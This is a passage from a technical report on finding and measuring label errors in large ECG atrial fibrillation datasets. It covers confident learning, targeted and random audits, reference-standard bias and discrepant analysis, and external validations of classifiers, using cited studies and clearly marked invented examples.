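The number of AF cases that both the cardiologists and the software miss depends on how closely their errors are related. If the cardiologists missed 5% of AF and the software independently missed 12%, both would miss 0.6%, or about 250 ECGs in a collection with 41,862 found cases. In the English trial, GPs and software missed the same eight of 99 cases. At that rate, about 3,600 AF tracings would be labeled "not AF", though they would make up only about one in 630 of the "not AF" labels.

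Very fast AF is a particular problem because software tends to report it as fast sinus rhythm, and a cardiologist can make the same mistake. If both do, the procedure accepts their shared diagnosis, so the ECG lacks an AF label and is also wrongly labeled as fast sinus rhythm. Heart rate can't be used to flag the error because it is above 100 in both rhythms.

The procedure also rejects a correct AF diagnosis without manual review if the cardiologist overlooks the AF and only one of the two automatic outputs reports it. This is probably uncommon, because both outputs rely on the same analysis of the rhythm. The rule saves a lot of work if a lone output is usually a false alarm, but Ribeiro and colleagues give no figures to show whether this is true for AF.

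### Less experienced reviewers

The students made the final decision on some of the hardest ECGs in the collection, although they had less experience than the cardiologists whose readings they were checking. They reviewed two kinds of AF cases. In the first, only the cardiologist had reported AF, and the beats were not irregular enough to meet the rule. In the second, both automatic outputs had reported AF but the cardiologist had not.

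Two fifth-year medical students each read half of the 827 ECGs in the CODE test set. Together they called AF on 21 tracings and were right on 12, a PPV of 57%, and they missed one of the 13 true cases. Two cardiology residents were right on 10 of their 13 AF calls and missed three true cases. A cardiologist who reviewed the errors attributed seven of the students' ten AF errors to a misunderstanding of the definitions and the other three to noise.

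When the software wrongly reports AF and the cardiologist correctly does not, students who report AF too readily would tend to side with the software and replace a correct label with a wrong one. The re-reading was supervised, though, whereas the two students in the test worked without help. The risk of such errors depends largely on how many of the 34,512 ECGs the supervising cardiologist looked at and whether the students could see the earlier readings, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't report either.

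Students were used to keep costs down. According to the database article, manual review was feasible because each abnormality in this phase appeared on fewer than 3% of the ECGs. More common findings, such as signs of an enlarged left atrium, would produce too many disagreements to re-read, and the team expected to need another method for them. AF, at 1.8%, is rare enough for manual review, so having cardiologists re-read its disputed tracings might have been affordable. If the 4,343 AF tracings are the whole AF part of the review, one person reading 200 a day could finish them in about a month.

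### Rules based on 100 ECGs

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of a rule's error rate. If three of 100 re-read diagnoses are mistaken, the true rate could be from 0.6% to 8.5%. Of the 26,033 diagnoses of right bundle branch block that the rule accepted, between about 160 and 2,200 could then be wrong. If the team picked the AF threshold of 646 because it worked best on its 100 ECGs, the AF rule will probably do somewhat worse on the others.

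Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that the acceptance rules introduced false positives amounting to less than 3% of the total number of exams. Taken literally, this limit is too loose to be reassuring. Three percent of 2.3 million exams is about 70,000, and the rules accepted only about 81,000 diagnoses, so the estimate would be true even if 86% of those diagnoses were wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues may have meant 3% of the accepted diagnoses, which would be about 2,400 errors across five abnormalities.

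The supplement contains one direct check of finished labels, although not for AF. Staff changes at the telehealth center had lowered the quality of reports from October 2016 to June 2017. A cardiologist re-read 200 ECGs from that period on which a trained network contradicted the label, 100 for each type of bundle branch block. The network was right on 86 of the ECGs for right bundle branch block and 83 of those for left. About 170 of the 200 labels were therefore wrong, even though all had already been through the comparison with the Glasgow program. The overall error rate of the labels can't be estimated from this sample, because it included only labels that the network contradicted, from a period when the reports were worse.

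## Finding wrong labels with the classifier itself and with targeted audits

A trained network can help find errors in the labels it learned from, as in the bundle branch block check in CODE. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe a fixed procedure for doing this in *Confident Learning*, and their free software, cleanlab, works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### How confident learning works

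The procedure needs the existing labels and, for every ECG, the network's probability for each diagnosis. It has four steps:

1. **Predict on unseen ECGs.** Because a network can memorize wrong labels, researchers split the archive into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has had its turn. All of a patient's ECGs should go into the same part, or the network could learn an error from one tracing and repeat it on the next.
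2. **Set a threshold for each diagnosis.** The threshold for AF is the average AF probability among the ECGs labeled AF.
3. **Compare given and probable labels.** An ECG's probable label is the diagnosis whose probability reaches its threshold, or the most probable one if several do. If none does, the ECG is left out of the count.
4. **Rank the suspects.** The ECGs with the lowest probability for their given label go to the top of the list for experts to re-read.

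Here are five invented ECGs, with thresholds of 0.95 for sinus rhythm, 0.80 for AF and 0.45 for flutter:

| ECG | Given label | Sinus | AF | Flutter | Probable label | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AF | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | AF | – |
| B | AF | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Sinus | 1 |
| C | AF | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 | Flutter | 3 |
| D | AF | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | None | – |
| E | Sinus | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.03 | AF | 2 |

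ECG C is on the list although AF is its most probable diagnosis. This network rarely gives flutter a high probability, so 0.47 is high for flutter, while 0.51 is low for AF. ECG D is not on the list because its probabilities do not clearly favor one diagnosis.

Counting a whole archive of 10,000 ECGs in this way might give:

| Given label | Probably sinus | Probably AF | Probably flutter | Left out |
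|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus (9,500) | 7,584 | 12 | 4 | 1,900 |
| AF (400) | 15 | 270 | 15 | 100 |
| Flutter (100) | 4 | 8 | 68 | 20 |

The 58 ECGs off the diagonal are the ones whose labels may be wrong. To estimate the total number of errors, the procedure scales each row up to include the ECGs it left out. In the AF row, 30 of the 300 counted labels look wrong, which suggests that 40 of all 400 are wrong. Scaling the other rows the same way brings the estimate for the whole archive to 75 wrong labels.

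Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true diagnosis, but for AF it also depends on the tracing. In the earlier example, physicians labeled 60% of the ECGs with frequent premature beats as AF, so the network would output about 0.6 for AF and 0.4 for sinus rhythm on these ECGs. Neither value reaches its threshold, so the procedure would flag none of the wrong labels. If physicians had labeled 85% of these ECGs as AF, the output would pass the AF threshold, and the procedure would flag the 15% that they had labeled correctly.

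### How many errors it misses

To count the errors that confident learning misses, people have to check every label, including those it did not flag. Larson and Leach (2026) report such a check on scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. Over about two years, seven undergraduates reviewed 400,000 pages from tobacco lawsuits, each labeled with one of 16 document types.

In the test set, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated this share at only 2% to 6%, depending on the network, and flagged 10% to 23% of the bad labels. Of the labels it flagged, 40% to 57% were bad, a far higher share than in a random sample. A simpler rule, which flagged every page where the network's top choice differed from the label, found 24% to 38% of the bad labels with a similar share of false alarms.

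The most accurate network found the fewest errors, perhaps because it had best learned the archive's labeling patterns. Many of the errors followed a consistent pattern. For example, 84% of the documents relabeled from "letter" were actually memos.

Document types have vaguer boundaries than heart rhythms, so these percentages may not carry over to ECGs. But errors in one direction are also common in AF labels, such as when hospital physicians record atrial flutter as AF.

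### Rhythm labels in PTB-XL

Doggart, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Identification of Label Errors in Large Electrocardiogram Datasets*, applied confident learning to seven rhythm diagnoses in the German PTB-XL dataset. They trained their network on three quarters of a separate collection of 368,202 ECGs with overread reports and validated it on the rest. Because the network had not trained on PTB-XL's labels, it could expose labeling practices peculiar to that dataset, but it could still repeat errors common in overread reports generally.

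The procedure flagged 515 of the 21,837 ECGs. Two experienced readers reviewed the 200 most suspicious and sent the 10 they could not agree on to an outside cardiologist:

| Rhythm label in PTB-XL | ECGs | Network's suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 122 | 118 |
| Missing | 36 | 30 |
| Right | 42 | 8 |

(In the last eight cases, the ECG had two rhythm labels, and the second was wrong.)

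So 158 of the 200 (79%) had a wrong or missing label. Finding the missing labels is less impressive, since a simple database search would also have listed them.

Most of the corrections changed the label from AF to flutter. Among the 200 ECGs, the number labeled AF fell from 124 to 40, and the number labeled flutter rose from 2 to 90. These are net figures, but they fit the finding of Shiyovich and colleagues that most hospital patients with true flutter had a diagnosis of AF. The total for AF and flutter together rose only from 126 to 130, so the corrections matter much less for a classifier that combines the two.

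A few of the ECGs labeled AF showed other rhythms. One was sinus rhythm in which every other beat was a premature ventricular beat, and another was fast sinus rhythm with left bundle branch block.

Doggart and colleagues suggest that applying the network's labels without review would probably improve the dataset. Among these 200 ECGs, it would have corrected 118 labels, filled in 30 missing ones and made 34 correct ones wrong. But these were the most suspicious cases, and the ratio of corrections to new errors could be worse further down the list. In the document audit, about half of the flagged labels were right, and automatic relabeling would have replaced them with wrong ones.

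The readers saw both the existing label and the network's suggestion, which may have swayed them on tracings where AF and flutter are hard to tell apart. Three of the five authors worked for PulseAI, a Belfast company with an interest in the result, and the first two readers did their review internally. PulseAI also owns the training data, so outsiders cannot retrain the network. PTB-XL is public, however, so another group could repeat the search with a different network and readers who do not see its suggestions.

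### Why 1.86% is not the error rate

Doggart and colleagues estimate that 1.86% of PTB-XL's rhythm labels are wrong. They applied the 79% error rate from the top 200 flagged ECGs to all 515 flagged ECGs, which gives about 407 errors among the dataset's 21,837 ECGs.

The first problem makes the estimate too high. The 200 reviewed ECGs were the most suspicious of the 515, so a smaller share of the other 315 are probably mislabeled. The flagged ECGs would account for an error rate of 0.7% if none of those 315 were mislabeled, and 2.2% if all of them were.

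The second problem makes the estimate too low, possibly by much more. The calculation treats all 21,322 unflagged labels as correct, although nobody re-read any of those ECGs. If 1% of the labels were wrong, that would add 213 errors and raise the error rate by almost one percentage point. If confident learning missed as large a share of the errors here as it did in the document audit, the true rate would be several times the estimate. Re-reading a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged ECGs would have reduced this uncertainty considerably.

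### Undocumented AF in sleep recordings

A much simpler model found AF that was missing from the labels of a large American sleep study. In *Digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence for mass diagnosis of atrial fibrillation*, Chocron, Efraim and colleagues (2020) analyzed overnight single-lead ECGs from 2,963 people. Their model used only the timing of the beats to classify each run of 60 beats, and it flagged a recording if at least 20% of the runs looked like AF.

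Two cardiology interns independently re-read the 66 recordings labeled AF and 52 without an AF label that the model had flagged. They agreed on 106 of the 118, and a senior cardiologist reviewed the other 12. The final count was 70 recordings with AF, 16 of which had not been labeled AF.

These 16 may not have been reading errors, because the labels came from a separate ten-second ECG and AF that comes and goes could easily have been absent during those ten seconds. The labels were still wrong for the overnight recordings, so a classifier trained on them would have learned from 16 mislabeled examples.

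The model's 35 false alarms were rhythms often mistaken for AF, including 18 cases of sinus rhythm with premature beats and 14 of sinus rhythm with very uneven spacing between beats. Nobody re-read the nearly 2,800 recordings that had neither an AF label nor a flag from the model. They may contain more AF, particularly AF with a steady pulse, which a model based on timing tends to miss. One of the model's two known misses was a slow, very regular atrial flutter.

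### Checking a report against its tracing

A language model can also check the individual statements in a report. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,000 reports from MIMIC-IV-ECG, the Boston collection. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to split each report into findings, such as "irregular rhythm" or "wide QRS", and to write code that tests each finding on the tracing.

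Physicians then examined the failed reports in a development set of about 100 reports. In 17% of the failed reports, the report was wrong and the code was right. In 63%, the tool that marks the waves on the tracing was at fault. Roughly a third of reports failed at least one check in the main test. If the rate was similar in the development set, the 17% may amount to only about six faulty reports.

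One of the faulty reports described AF, but nobody disputed the rhythm. The reviewing physicians objected to its mention of an incomplete right bundle branch block and to some of the changes it described after the QRS complex. The example shows that the method can find a faulty report, but not that it finds reports that wrongly describe AF.

### Random and targeted audits in Minas Gerais

The Brazilian telehealth service runs its random audits every month, according to *CODE-II*. A random sample represents the service's whole output but contains few ECGs with AF. If 1.9% of ECGs show AF, the 2,213 reports that Gomes counted from the 2018 and 2019 audits would include only about 42 with AF.

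Rigueira, Evangelista and colleagues, in *Optimizing ECG Audits*, tried to select more useful cases to audit from CODE-15%. For each of five diagnoses, they took the ECGs with that label and mixed in 20,000 labeled as having none of the dataset's six abnormalities. A program compressed each tracing to 16 numbers and, without using the labels, sorted similar tracings into two groups, one mostly normal and one mostly abnormal. The researchers chose as audit candidates the ECGs with an abnormal label that ended up in the mostly normal group.

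Readers who could not see the labels disagreed with 39% of the candidates on average, compared with 12% in the usual audits. The usual audits cover all diagnoses and show the auditor the original report, so the 14% disagreement on typical cases of the same five diagnoses is a fairer comparison. The gain also varied by diagnosis:

| Label | Disagreement, typical ECGs | Disagreement, candidates |
|---|---|---|
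| Fast sinus rhythm | 9% | 50% |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 20% | 51% |
| Right bundle branch block | 9% | 41% |
| Left bundle branch block | 20% | 41% |
| AF | 13% | 12% |

There was no gain for AF. The readers disagreed with the labels of about 2 of 17 candidates and 6 of 45 typical cases, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The grouping worked poorly, putting a third of all ECGs labeled AF in the normal group. Perhaps the compressed tracings captured the shape of the beats better than their irregular spacing.

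A disagreement is also not a confirmed error. Rigueira and colleagues call the readers cardiologists in one place and senior cardiology students in another, and report no adjudication.

This selection can find only false AF labels, because every candidate had an abnormal label. Readers could have looked for missed AF by checking the 447 ECGs labeled normal that fell into the AF group, but they did not.

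A follow-up, *From Signals to Graphs* (Evangelista, Rigueira and colleagues, 2025), turned each tracing into a network of points, linking two points if a straight line between them passed above the signal in between. It combined measurements of this network with ordinary statistics of the tracing. Disagreement among the new candidates averaged 58% across four diagnoses weighted equally, though their numbers of ECGs differed greatly. Pooling all 86 candidates gives about 48%.

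The follow-up left out AF. It covered the two bundle branch blocks and slow and fast sinus rhythm, which Evangelista and colleagues chose because they form coherent groups. They measured, among other things, the variation in RR intervals, so the method could be extended to AF. It would probably pick out ECGs labeled AF whose beats are regular, but miss those with premature beats.

### What an hour of expert time finds

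Suppose two experts read each selected ECG, at 25 ECGs an hour. Checking 100 ECGs then takes eight hours of expert time in total, and the return depends almost entirely on which ECGs they get:

| ECGs to re-read | Wrong labels per 100 | Expert time per wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random, any label | 0.3 | 27 hours |
| Random, labeled AF or flutter | 4.5 | 1.8 hours |
| The 200 most suspicious in PTB-XL | 61 | 8 minutes |

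The first row uses the error rate from the earlier worked example, and the second uses the Swedish estimate. The third row excludes missing labels and covers several rhythms, mainly flutter labeled AF. In the sleep study, 31 of every 100 flagged recordings without an AF label turned out to show AF, but an overnight recording takes longer to read than a routine ECG.

A first step is to re-read ECGs labeled AF before those labeled "not AF." This requires no neural network and cuts the time needed to find each error from 27 hours to less than two. It finds only ECGs wrongly labeled AF, so finding missed AF requires a different search.

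Confident learning saves experts far more time at the top of its list of suspect labels than further down. They could stop when errors are no more common than in a random sample of AF labels. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem of improving labels with limited resources. Review time also varies by case. A clear sinus rhythm labeled AF needs two quick readings, while a doubtful tracing may need a third reader and still remain unresolved.

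A high return does not mean that a method finds most of the errors, and each method misses a different kind:

| Method | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Confident learning, network from the same archive | Those that most similar ECGs share |
| Confident learning, network from another archive | Those common to both archives |
| Disagreement with diagnostic software | Those the software shares |
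| Clustering, as used in Minas Gerais | Missed AF, and false AF on typical-looking tracings |
| Random sampling | None in particular, but it finds few of any kind |

Combining methods helps if they miss different errors. Confident learning with a network trained on another archive might catch a false AF label that both the physician and the diagnostic software supported. But sinus rhythm with hidden P waves and several premature beats can mislead all three.

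### Estimating the errors that remain

The results of a targeted search cannot show how many wrong labels it missed. Estimating that number requires checking a random sample of the ECGs it did not select.

Auditing a random sample of unflagged AF labels is feasible. If experts re-read 300 and find nine wrong, the remaining error rate is about 3%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 5.6%. The experts should not see the existing labels, and mixing a few flagged ECGs into the batch would keep them from assuming that every label is probably right.

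A sample of that size is of little use for checking "not AF" labels. In the example with 100,000 ECGs, 90 of the 98,094 ECGs labeled "not AF" showed AF. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them, and finding zero errors in 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, or about 980 missed cases.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the experts' time. Researchers divide the ECGs into groups, sample more heavily from the groups where wrong labels are more likely, and weight the results by group size. *Robustness of Residual Network in Predicting PR Interval Trained using Noisy Labels* describes an example from the University of Michigan, in which a heart rhythm specialist reviewed a stratified sample of 200 ECGs without seeing which values came from the labels and which from a network. Based on this review, researchers estimated that about 4% of the PR interval labels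 in a collection of roughly a million ECGs were wrong.

Missed AF would be a particular risk among fast rhythms labeled sinus tachycardia and among ECGs labeled "not AF" to which a network gives a raised AF probability. The large group of apparently ordinary tracings would still limit the precision of any estimate of missed cases. To show with reasonable confidence that 96,000 such ECGs hide no more than 100 cases of AF, experts would have to re-read about 2,900 of them without finding any. At 25 an hour, one reader would need about three weeks.

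Even a random sample can slightly underestimate the share of bad labels. Larson and Leach estimated from a sample of 16,000 pages that 9.8% of the training labels were wrong or ambiguous, but their full review found 10.5%. They suggest that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many similar cases. An expert who reads a few hundred scattered ECGs could likewise miss a service's habit of labeling flutter as AF, because each tracing looks plausible as AF when read alone.

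## Measuring accuracy when the reference reading can be wrong

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its output with a reference standard, the reading they treat as correct. That reading is sometimes wrong, and the error then counts against a classifier that read the ECG correctly and in favor of one that made the same mistake.

### How researchers build a reference standard

The cheapest reference is the report already in the archive. The alternatives need new readings by several people:

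| Reference | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The existing clinical report | Hospital tests by Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues | Same kinds of errors as the training labels |
| Two readers, and a third for disputes | CODE test set of Ribeiro and colleagues | The first two can make the same mistake |
| Majority vote | Test set of *CODE-II* | A hard ECG can mislead most readers |
| Panel that discusses each case | Lindow and colleagues | One member can sway the others |

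Extra readers remove chance errors. Suppose each reader misreads a certain kind of tracing one time in ten, independently of the others. The first two make the same mistake on 1% of these tracings and disagree on 18%. A third reader who settles the disputes gets a tenth of them wrong, which adds 1.8%, so the reference is wrong on 2.8%. In general, if each reader has an error rate of *e*, the reference has an error rate of

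*e*² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) × *e* = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

A majority vote of three gives exactly the same result, but all three have to read every tracing.

Adding readers doesn't help with tracings that mislead most people. If each reader has a 60% chance of mistaking a certain pattern of premature beats for AF, the formula gives a 65% chance that the reference is wrong, which is worse than a single reader.

The formula also assumes that readers work independently, which they often don't. In the CODE test set, the third cardiologist knew what the first two had decided. The readers could also see the Glasgow program's measurements, and a missing PR interval would suggest that the program had found no P waves. The same program had helped to correct the network's training labels, so the network and the reference could share some of the program's errors.

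### How far experts agree on AF

Agreement between readers varies enormously with the recordings and the people reading them:

| Readers and recordings | Kappa for AF | When either reader said AF, both did |
|---|---|---|
| Two cardiologists, English screening trial | About 0.98 | 97% |
| Two cardiologists, CODE test set | 0.831 | 71% |
| Pairs of physicians, Amsterdam intensive care | 0.49 (median) | 42% |

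The last column and the first kappa are estimates from the published figures. In the English trial, the cardiologists differed on AF in seven of about 2,600 tracings. A kappa of 0.831 on the 827 CODE tracings would result if the two cardiologists agreed on 10 cases of AF and differed on four tracings. Two fewer disagreements would have raised it to about 0.91, so the CODE value is imprecise.

The Amsterdam figure comes from *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* (Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues, 2026). Six physicians trained in ECG interpretation read 600 ten-second recordings from bedside monitors. Two of them read each recording independently, and a senior cardiology clinician settled disagreements. Eight recordings were excluded as too noisy, and 117 of the remaining 592 showed AF. If each physician in a typical pair called AF on about a fifth of the recordings, the two disagreed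 on roughly one recording in six.

These recordings were much harder to read than routine ECGs. Most had only two or eight leads, and the patients were critically ill, some of them just after heart surgery. Agreement can fall to 0.49 in such poor conditions, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a 12-lead ECG from a clinic.

When two readers often disagree, the person who settles their disputes has a lot of influence over the reference. The final CODE reference has 13 cases of AF. If the first two cardiologists agreed on 10 of them, the third decided the other three, nearly a quarter of the AF cases in the test.

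### How a flawed reference can favor a flawed classifier

In an invented test of 10,000 ECGs, 200 show AF. The archived reports identify 182 of these cases, miss 18 and wrongly mention AF on 30 ECGs without it. A classifier trained on similar reports identifies 185 cases, misses 15 and wrongly calls AF on 25 ECGs without it. Of the classifier's errors, 20 false calls and 10 misses are on ECGs where the reports contain the same error.

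If the researchers use the reports as the reference, the classifier appears to have a sensitivity of 92.9% and a PPV of 93.8%. A reader who made no mistakes would score lower, at 85.8% and 91.0%, because they would disagree with every error in the reports, while the classifier repeats many of those errors.

Errors in the reference may have lowered the measured accuracy of a real network. Ribeiro and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger test sets taken from the training archive, using the archive's corrected labels as the reference. The results differed significantly only when they split the ECGs by date and tested on the newest 5%. They attribute this to changes over time in how the telehealth center operated. If those changes affected the reports, errors in the reference could explain part of the difference.

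Credit for repeating label errors is harder to detect, because the only sign is a good score. Galanty and colleagues trained and tested a network separately on each of four public collections, reasoning that a high score indicates consistent labels. The F1 score for AF in the German PTB-XL dataset was 0.923. But Doggart and colleagues had found dozens of flutter tracings labeled AF in that dataset. A network that had learned to call flutter AF would be marked correct whenever the test label contained the same error. Galanty and colleagues acknowledge that a network can score well by learning systematic errors in the labels.

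The choice of reference sometimes makes only a modest difference. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* compared one program's output on 8,528 recordings with two sets of labels, one from a public competition and one from outside cardiologists. The PPV for AF was 75.2% with the competition labels and 78.0% with the cardiologists' labels, and the sensitivity was 83.3% and 84.2%, respectively.

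### Re-reading only the disagreements

In the invented test, the score becomes less accurate if experts try to improve the reference by re-reading only the ECGs on which the classifier and the report disagree. There are only 28 of these, so the work takes about an hour.

Suppose the experts read all 28 correctly. The 20 false AF calls that the classifier shares with the reports stay in the reference as true AF, and the 10 shared misses stay in it as "not AF". The classifier now appears to have found 205 of 210 cases, with only five false alarms:

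| Reference | Classifier: sensitivity | Classifier: PPV | Perfect reader: sensitivity | Perfect reader: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as archived | 92.9% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| Reports with disagreements re-read | 97.6% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| The truth | 92.5% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier makes 40 errors, but the re-reading leaves only 10 of them visible. Let TP be the number of AF cases it finds, FP its false alarms and FN its misses, and let *F* and *M* be the false alarms and misses that it shares with the report. Then:

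- Apparent sensitivity = (TP + *F*) / (TP + *F* + FN − *M*)
- Apparent PPV = (TP + *F*) / (TP + FP)

If *F* and *M* are zero, both formulas give the true values, so the perfect reader gets the right score. Every error the classifier shares with the reference raises its apparent result. Correct re-reading can also only raise a classifier's score, because it can turn an apparent error into a success, but the experts never see the ECGs on which an apparent success is really an error.

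Statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis. They criticized it in the 1990s, when laboratories used it to evaluate new DNA tests for chlamydia. A new test often found infections in samples where the old one had missed them. Re-testing only those samples could confirm the new test's successes but could not reveal errors that both tests had made.

Removing the bias in the PPV takes little expert time. In the invented test, the classifier and the report agree on AF for 197 ECGs. One expert could re-read all of them in about eight hours and would find the 20 shared false alarms.

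Sensitivity is much harder to correct, because the 10 shared misses are hidden among 9,775 ECGs that both call "not AF". A study that re-reads every AF call but few of the other ECGs can therefore give a sound PPV but overestimate sensitivity.

### The two Brazilian test sets

On the 827 CODE test ECGs, the network of Ribeiro and colleagues found 10 of the 13 AF cases with no false alarms, for a sensitivity of 77%, a PPV of 100% and an F1 score of 0.870. The cardiology residents had an F1 score of 0.769, the medical students 0.706 and the emergency residents 0.696. The emergency residents found eight of the 13 cases and gave two false alarms.

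Thirteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. The perfect PPV is also uncertain, because no false alarms on 814 ECGs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, with AF on 1.8% of ECGs, the PPV would be just under 80%. Ribeiro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the network and the human readers for most diagnoses, and write that they cannot claim the network is better.

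The reference reading adds more uncertainty because, in a test this small, the result can depend heavily on one person. The three cases the network missed may have been the ones the third cardiologist had to decide. If so, a different decision on them would have raised the network's sensitivity from 77% to 100%.

The researchers also set the network's threshold for each diagnosis to the value that gave the highest F1 score on the test ECGs. This tends to overstate how well a network will do on new ECGs. The residents and students had no comparable chance to adjust.

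*Decoding 2.3 million ECGs* describes a later network and appears to use the same 827 ECGs. The network's F1 score across all the abnormalities was 0.948, against 0.945 for the better of two senior cardiologists and 0.938 for the previous best network. The plausible ranges overlap almost completely, so these results don't establish a ranking. If the reference was built from these two cardiologists' readings, the comparison favors them, because any reading they agreed on counted as correct by definition.

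The *CODE-II* test set is a large improvement. It has 8,475 ECGs recorded between 2018 and 2025 from patients who do not appear in the training data. About 220 of the ECGs show AF, so a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The researchers set the thresholds in advance on separate data.

The network's average precision for AF was 0.950, where random guessing would give 0.026. Average precision depends on how common AF is. The test set deliberately includes extra cases of rare diagnoses, and 2.6% of its ECGs show AF, compared with 1.9% in the service's ordinary work. A PPV of 90% in the test would correspond to about 87% in daily use.

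The reviewers disagreed on at least one of the 66 diagnoses in 2,166 exams (25.6%), and these disagreements were settled by majority rule. Probably far fewer exams involved a dispute about AF. However, the ECGs come from the same telehealth service as the training data. If its cardiologists tend to misread a certain pattern as AF, the training labels and the reference may both contain that error, and the score would not reveal it.

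A still more precise test would take a lot of reading time. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within three points takes nearly 400 AF cases. If 1.8% of ECGs show AF, finding that many cases takes about 21,000 randomly chosen ECGs. Two readers who each read all of them at 25 an hour would need about 1,700 hours in total. This is why researchers so often select ECGs that a program has already called AF.

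### A network against older software and its overreaders

*A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* used both kinds of sample. The first came from 24,123 consecutive ECGs. Experts re-read a random 500 of the 858 that at least one program, Veritas or the new network from the company Cardiologs, had labeled as AF. For the second, experts who could not see the programs' readings read 1,473 random ECGs from a separate database.

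| Reader | Accuracy, 500 ECGs with an AF call | Sensitivity, random sample | Specificity, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologs network | 91.2% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Veritas | 80.2% | 87% | 98.7% |
| Veritas, then physician | 90.0% | – | – |

The 91.2% accuracy was measured on a deliberately difficult set, since every ECG in it had an AF call from at least one program. In the random sample, the network made about 10 errors on 1,473 ECGs, an accuracy of about 99.3%. Either figure should be reported with the sample it came from.

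The random sample also gives a rough estimate of PPV. The network found about 36 of the 39 AF cases and gave about seven false alarms, for a PPV of about 84%. Veritas found about 34 and gave about 19 false alarms, for a PPV of about 64%. The difference in specificity was statistically significant but the difference in sensitivity was not, so there is evidence that the network gave fewer false alarms but not that it found more AF.

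The results don't support the claim in the full title that the network also outperformed the physicians' overreading. The difference between 91.2% and 90.0% is six ECGs out of 500 and was not statistically significant, and in the abstract, the two are called equal. The plausible range given there for the network, 82.4% to 94.4%, extends much further below 91.2% than above it. A sample of 500 would normally give about 88% to 94%, so the lower limit may be a misprint.

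Experts re-read all 500 ECGs, including those on which both programs agreed, so the study avoids discrepant analysis for false alarms. The network was right on 90% of the ECGs that Veritas got wrong, which leaves about 10 that both got wrong. Every ECG in the sample had at least one AF call, so if the programs were judged only on whether AF was present, both had called AF on these ECGs when it was absent. Discrepant analysis, which re-reads only the ECGs on which the programs disagree, would have counted them as true AF.

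The 500 ECGs include only those on which at least one program suggested AF. They leave out AF that both programs missed, whether or not physicians caught it, and false AF diagnoses that physicians made without a program's suggestion. The 90.0% therefore describes physicians' performance only when a program had already suggested AF. Because the physicians had seen the Veritas reading, the figure also doesn't show how well they would have done alone or with the network's output.

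Cardiologs had an interest in the outcome, and its founders, Yann Fleureau and Jia Li, are among the study's authors. The study is still useful evidence, and its design is better than most, but an independent group should repeat it with a current version of the network.

### A panel as the judge

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested a network against two references. They had 992,748 ECGs from 365,009 patients, recorded between 2003 and 2018, and trained the network to recognize 38 diagnoses. They first compared its output on 91,440 test ECGs with cardiologists' diagnoses from routine care. Then a committee of three electrophysiologists, cardiologists who specialize in heart rhythm, agreed on a reading for each ECG in another set. The researchers scored the network, the routine diagnoses and GE's diagnostic software against the committee's readings.

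This second comparison is more useful because it can show that a routine diagnosis was wrong. A network tested only against routine diagnoses can never appear better than the physicians who made them. When the committee's diagnoses were the reference, the network did better than the cardiologists on average in all five groups of diagnoses, including rhythm.

AF was one of the few exceptions. The network's F1 score was 0.847, compared with 0.881 for the cardiologists, though it still beat the GE software. The gap is small and could be due to chance, but a network that outperforms physicians on average may not do so for AF.

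### Large tests at other hospitals

An external validation tests a classifier on ECGs from places that did not supply its training data. In the largest one in this report, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested their two Montreal networks on 881,403 ECGs from 11 other datasets. The overall AUROC was 0.98 in both the public collections and the seven hospitals, compared with 0.99 in Montreal. The AUROC for rhythm disorders was above 0.92.

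For the seven hospitals and one of the public datasets, about 562,000 ECGs in all, a language model extracted the reference labels from the existing reports. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues call these labels accurate ground truth because the model reproduced the experts' labels for the text almost perfectly. But that agreement doesn't show that the reports themselves were correct. Testing against these labels gives good evidence that the networks work with other hospitals' equipment and patients. It can't show whether the networks are more accurate than the physicians who wrote the reports, even with half a million more ECGs of the same kind.

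After the researchers added a program to clean and rescale the signals, the AUROC in a Canadian study of aging rose from 0.828 to 0.995. Differences in recording equipment can therefore reduce a classifier's performance far more than the label errors usually found in reports, but they are also easier to notice and fix.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. For example, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 might have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 1.8% of ECGs show AF, only 26% of its AF calls would be correct. In *Position*, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) survey 28 papers on networks that learn general features of the ECG, and criticize the reliance on AUROC. The main result in 25 of the papers was an AUROC averaged over all diagnoses, and 10 gave no results for individual diagnoses. Twelve gave no confidence intervals for their main results.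 Berger and colleagues recommend also reporting average precision, and leaving out diagnoses with too few test cases.

The Amsterdam study shows that a network can raise many false alarms when it moves to a very different setting. The researchers first tested a public version of the ECG-FM network trained on the MIMIC-IV-ECG labels, which they describe as machine-generated. It detected 96.5% of the AF in the expert-labeled recordings, but only 36% of its AF calls were correct, so it raised about 200 false alarms on 592 recordings.

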